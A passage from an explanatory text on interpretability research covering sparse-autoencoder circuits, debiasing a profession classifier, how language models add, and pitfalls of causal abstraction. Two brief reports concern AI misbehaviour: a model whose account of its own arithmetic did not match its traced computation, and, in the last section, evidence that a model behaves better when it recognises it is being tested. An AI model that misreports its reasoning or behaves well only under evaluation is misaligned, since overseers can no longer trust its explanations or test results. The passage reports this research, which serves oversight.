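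They tested the method on subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model has to choose between "does" and "do", and the nearest noun, "managers", wrongly suggests "do". The researchers kept a circuit intact, replaced everything outside it with average values, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. SAE circuits with fewer than 100 parts accounted for most of the performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison somewhat favours the SAEs, because a single error term can carry far more information than a neuron.

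Marks and colleagues also labelled the parts of one circuit for this kind of sentence. Some features detected whether the main subject was singular or plural and promoted matching verbs. Others detected the boundaries of the inserted clause and moved the information about the subject to the clause's end. This is close to the grammatical rule, so it nearly meets the strongest form of the demand. But the circuit had 86 parts and accounted for only about 21% of the model's performance. They left out parts with weaker effects to keep it small enough to label.

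### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues then used a circuit to repair a model that had learned a shortcut. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

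The repair, which they call SHIFT, had four steps:

1. Find the circuit behind the classifier's correct answers. It contained 67 features.
2. Read the texts that activate each feature most, and the words whose probabilities change most without it, and judge whether the feature is relevant to profession. The researchers judged that 55 were not. Some, for instance, promoted words associated with women in women's biographies.
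3. Set those 55 features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the original, ambiguous biographies.

None of these steps used balanced labels. In the results below, profession accuracy is the share of predictions that match the person's profession, and gender accuracy is the share that match the person's gender. A classifier that ignored gender would have a gender accuracy of about 50%. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

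| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
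| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The first two columns also show how accurate the classifier was for people who did and didn't fit the training pattern. A correct answer for a male professor or a female nurse counts towards both accuracies, while a correct answer for anyone else counts towards profession and against gender. Average accuracy is therefore profession + gender − 50 for people who fitted the pattern and profession − gender + 50 for the others. The original classifier was correct for 99.3% of the first group and 24.5% of the second. Removing the features changed these figures to 92.5% and 84.5%, and retraining changed them to 95.1% and 91.1%.

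Removing the features changed the classifier's answers in the expected way, which is strong evidence that it relied on them. The result also shows that reading features can supply information missing from the training labels. Marks and colleagues found almost none of the neurons interpretable, and using neurons instead of features worked much less well, even when they were chosen with the help of balanced labels.

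However, the researchers knew to look for gender because they had built the shortcut into the data. Someone who suspected nothing might have kept some of the features the researchers removed. People also had to judge which features were relevant. For example, a feature for the word "hospital" could help identify nurses, and someone would have to decide whether that is part of the profession or another shortcut.

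### Larger models and simpler methods

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, report the same test on two larger models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They also compare SHIFT with a concept bottleneck, a classifier that receives only measures of how closely a text's representation matches each concept on a list. Worst-group accuracies were:

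| Model | Original | SHIFT | SHIFT, retrained | Concept bottleneck | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.1% | 43.7% | 92.4% | 86.8% | 91.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.4% | 67.9% | 90.3% | 91.5% | 90.5% |

Removing features alone was not enough in these models. In the smaller one, gender accuracy fell from 79.5% to 51.6%, so little reliance on gender remained, but profession accuracy rose only from 69.6% to 72.8%. The removal probably also disrupted the classifier's use of profession. Retraining fixed this, and both models then did about as well as if trained on balanced data. But the concept bottleneck, which doesn't need an SAE, did almost as well on the smaller model and slightly better on the larger one.

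Yin and colleagues also propose a faster way to find circuits, which uses regression to predict later features from earlier ones and needs no interventions. On Gemma-2-9B it took 107 seconds instead of 908, with similar accuracy after the repair. However, it can link features that merely occur together. In a circuit for judging grammar, it connected words ending in "-self" to hunger and thirst, which Yin and colleagues attribute to biases in the training data. Regression may therefore be a good way to shortlist links, but researchers still have to intervene to confirm that the model uses them.

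SAEs have done worse in a broader comparison. If their features are the concepts a model uses, a classifier built on them should need fewer examples and cope better with poor data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes/no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. It compared choosing from five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the raw activations, with choosing from those five plus classifiers built on SAE features. In both cases, the method chosen was the one that did best on validation data.

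With plenty of balanced data, the second developer chose an SAE for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average. SAEs did not improve average performance when training examples were few or one class was rare. In separate direct comparisons, an SAE classifier was no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and it was often worse on eight datasets whose inputs had been changed, for example by translation into another language.

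The last result matters most here, because the hope was that readable concepts would hold up better under a distribution shift. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for spurious features that might explain that result. In one task, which was to detect the phrase "living room", the classifier used eight features. One was described as "mentions of living rooms", while another seemed to represent objects and materials from scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on the shifted data by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for one about logical entailment. The descriptions helped to find features worth removing, but the gains were small. The researchers also found that simpler methods could reveal spurious correlations about as well.

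These tests weaken the claim that SAE features are the model's own concepts, but they don't contradict the gender experiment. Kantamneni and colleagues gave every method labels for the property it had to detect, whereas Marks and colleagues needed SAE features because their labels couldn't separate profession from gender.

A more favourable result comes from Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), who built a detector of AI-written text from SAE features in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. For each feature, a language model wrote a short description and then used it to predict how strongly various documents would activate the feature. The researchers kept only features whose predicted and actual document rankings had a correlation of at least 0.7. This check is useful because it rejects descriptions that merely sound sensible.

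On text like the training data, the detector had an AUC of 0.969, compared with 0.998 for an ordinary fine-tuned network. On one test set from different sources, the detector did better, with 0.953 against 0.856. But with SAE features taken from the fine-tuned network instead of the original language model, the AUC on that test set was only 0.824. The improvement may therefore come mainly from using the language model without fine-tuning, rather than from the SAE.

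### How language models add

Addition is a good case for testing intermediate steps because the school method is familiar and anyone can check the answer. Studies in 2024 and 2025 found language models adding by other methods.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced most of the language models' correct arithmetic answers to a small set of neurons. Each neuron responded to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and made answers that fit the pattern more likely. Together, these weak effects favoured the correct answer, although no single neuron computed it. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

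*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that models represent numbers partly as positions on circles and add them by combining the angles. On a circle with ten positions, each step is 36 degrees. To add 36 and 59 on this circle, the model places 36 at 216 degrees, because its last digit is 6, and 59 at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 95. Circles with other numbers of positions, and a component that grows with the number's size, supply the rest of the answer.

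In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the sum and another computed its last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model gave a plausible explanation about carrying the 1, which didn't match the computation they had traced.

None of these methods follows the steps taught in school, but they aren't shortcuts. Addition depends on the values of the two numbers, and a number's size and last digit are both part of its value. A model that relied on the question's font would be using something irrelevant.

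A rough estimate and the last digit can together give the exact sum. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the sum ends in 5 and the estimate places it between 88 and 97, it must be 95. If the estimate only places it between 85 and 97, it could be 85 or 95. The method is reliable as long as the estimate is precise enough, while the school method works for numbers of any length.

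If a model adds numbers using a set of heuristics, the claim that it carries digits is wrong. But it has failed to learn addition only if the heuristics give wrong answers for some numbers. Held-out sums of the usual length may not include those numbers, so testing longer numbers would be more informative.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction makes it possible to state exactly what it means for a network to carry out the steps of an algorithm. The test works as follows:

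1. Write down an algorithm with a middle variable. For an input x, it computes v = f(x) and then the output y = g(x, v). In school addition, v can be the carry.
2. Choose two inputs, a base and a source. Let the base be 27 + 64 = 91, where the carry is 1, and the source 18 + 11 = 29, where it is 0.
3. Run the algorithm on the base, but replace its middle variable with the one from the source. Without the carry, the answer becomes 81.
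4. Run the network on both inputs. Copy the activation that supposedly represents the carry from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish.
5. Compare the outputs. The network matches the algorithm if the two agree for every pair of inputs. In practice, researchers report how often they agree on the pairs they test.

The middle variable may not have its own neuron, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the activations into new coordinates. They swap one of these coordinates and convert the result back.

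The X-ray network with hidden units c + t and c shows why this is necessary. It computes 3(c + t) − c = 2c + 3t. Suppose the middle variable is the tag, t. The base is an untagged scan with cloudiness 0.9, so its hidden units are (0.9, 0.9). The source is a tagged scan with cloudiness 0.1, so its hidden units are (1.1, 0.1). With the source's tag and the base's cloudiness, the algorithm gives 2 × 0.9 + 3 = 4.8. Copying only the first hidden unit from the source into the base gives 3 × 1.1 − 0.9 = 2.4 instead. But subtracting the second unit from the first gives a coordinate for the tag. Swapping that coordinate while keeping the second unit fixed changes the base's hidden units to (1.9, 0.9), and the output is 3 × 1.9 − 0.9 = 4.8, as required.

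Researchers usually find the map by training it to make the outputs agree. The map may then learn to pass the test for the wrong reason, which is the same problem the test is supposed to detect.

### Maps that fit too easily

The danger is greatest when the map can be any reversible function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, such a map can match any network to any algorithm. If every input produces different activations, an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. It can set one coordinate to "carry" or "no carry" even if the network never computes a carry, and convert each swapped combination back into activations that give the required answer. In one experiment, models with random weights matched an algorithm for a language task perfectly, even though they couldn't do the task.

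Even with a simple map, more than one explanation may fit, as Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. For example, a network might store three numbers, a, b and c, and output their sum. One algorithm for this adds a and b first, then c, and another adds b and c first, then a. If the map uses the coordinates a + b, b and c, swapping the first coordinate gives the output the first algorithm would give. If it uses b + c, a and b, swapping the first coordinate gives the output the second would give. Both algorithms pass for every pair of inputs, so the test can't show which order the network uses, or whether it uses any order.

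*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which standard brain-imaging analysis found apparent signs of social thinking in a dead fish. The paper points out that probes, SAEs, feature attribution and even causal tests can all produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. One precaution is to repeat an analysis on a randomly weighted network. If the explanation looks just as good, it provides little evidence about what the original model learned in training.

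### Parasite features

The usual protection against these problems is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations or other linear functions. Sutter and colleagues show that this isn't always enough. They use the term "parasite feature" for a false match that a map creates by connecting two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that controls the output.

Their example is an absurd grammar algorithm that uses a singular verb after a man and a plural verb after a woman. Competent language models don't do this, and continue both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is".

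Take the model with the unused gender neuron, and suppose that another direction in the same layer controls the verb, with positive values giving "are" and negative values giving "is". Writing gender first and number second, let the activations be

man: (−1, −0.5)

woman: (1, −0.5)

An alignment map can rotate the axes by 45 degrees and treat the diagonal between gender and number as its "gender" coordinate. Swapping this coordinate from the woman's sentence into the man's adds 1 to both values, so (−1, −0.5) becomes (0, 0.5). The difference in gender has made the number value positive, so the model continues with "are". This is the output that the absurd algorithm requires, even though the gender neuron affects nothing in the model.

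In this example, no rotation can raise the number value by more than 1, so a rotation would fail if the value started at −3. A general linear map can also stretch the change, so it could still move the value to the plural side. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the two kinds of input clearly enough and another controls the output, even if the two directions are unrelated.

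They then looked for such maps in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear function of just two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, these maps made the subject's gender control the verb's number, with stronger effects than rotations alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, they made a review's topic control its sentiment. Swapping in the topic from a sentence such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" could make the model more likely to call a concert review negative, although both sentences were positive. On new sentences, swaps between food and entertainment made the target label about 37 times as likely relative to the other label.

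The addition experiment is more worrying, because researchers might believe the model uses the algorithm. A 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed the carry as an intermediate variable. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, but rotations had failed to find a carry in it. The richer maps succeeded, and swapping the supposed carry changed the answer by 10, as the school method requires.

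Sutter and colleagues then trained maps to make the same carry information change the answer by each number from 1 to 9. No sensible method of addition does this, but every map was at least 96.6% accurate. Success with a change of 10 is therefore weak evidence that the model adds by carrying.

They also removed the two dimensions that the original map used. The model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it hardly needed the supposed carry to add. Removing two random dimensions left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. The drop was larger than that typical variation, so the original two dimensions may have played some small part. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that networks can also compensate for a missing component, so a small drop doesn't prove that the component was unused. The model may still represent a carry in some other, nonlinear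 way.

Besides the removal test, Sutter and colleagues use a second check, in which they move the activations to many points across the two dimensions and record the output at each. For ordinary subject–verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the parasite features, the inputs differed along one diagonal and the output changed along the other. This shows that the map joined separate directions, but the claim that they are unrelated still needs an argument. The researchers have no general definition of "unrelated", and there is a related dispute about whether an intervention can be faithful when it uses directions that normally have no effect on the output.

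Training a map for an absurd algorithm seems the most useful precaution, because it doesn't need such a definition. If the absurd algorithm does about as well as the sensible one, the test is too easy.

### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Developers have also used interventions to check whether a language model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. Its good behaviour would then depend on a cue that is missing in ordinary use, much as a pneumonia model's accuracy can depend on a hospital tag.

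Anthropic describes such a check in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on its tests of the model. Researchers identified internal representations associated with recognising a test and suppressed them while evaluating the model's behaviour. In some cases, this moderately increased the rate of misaligned behaviour.
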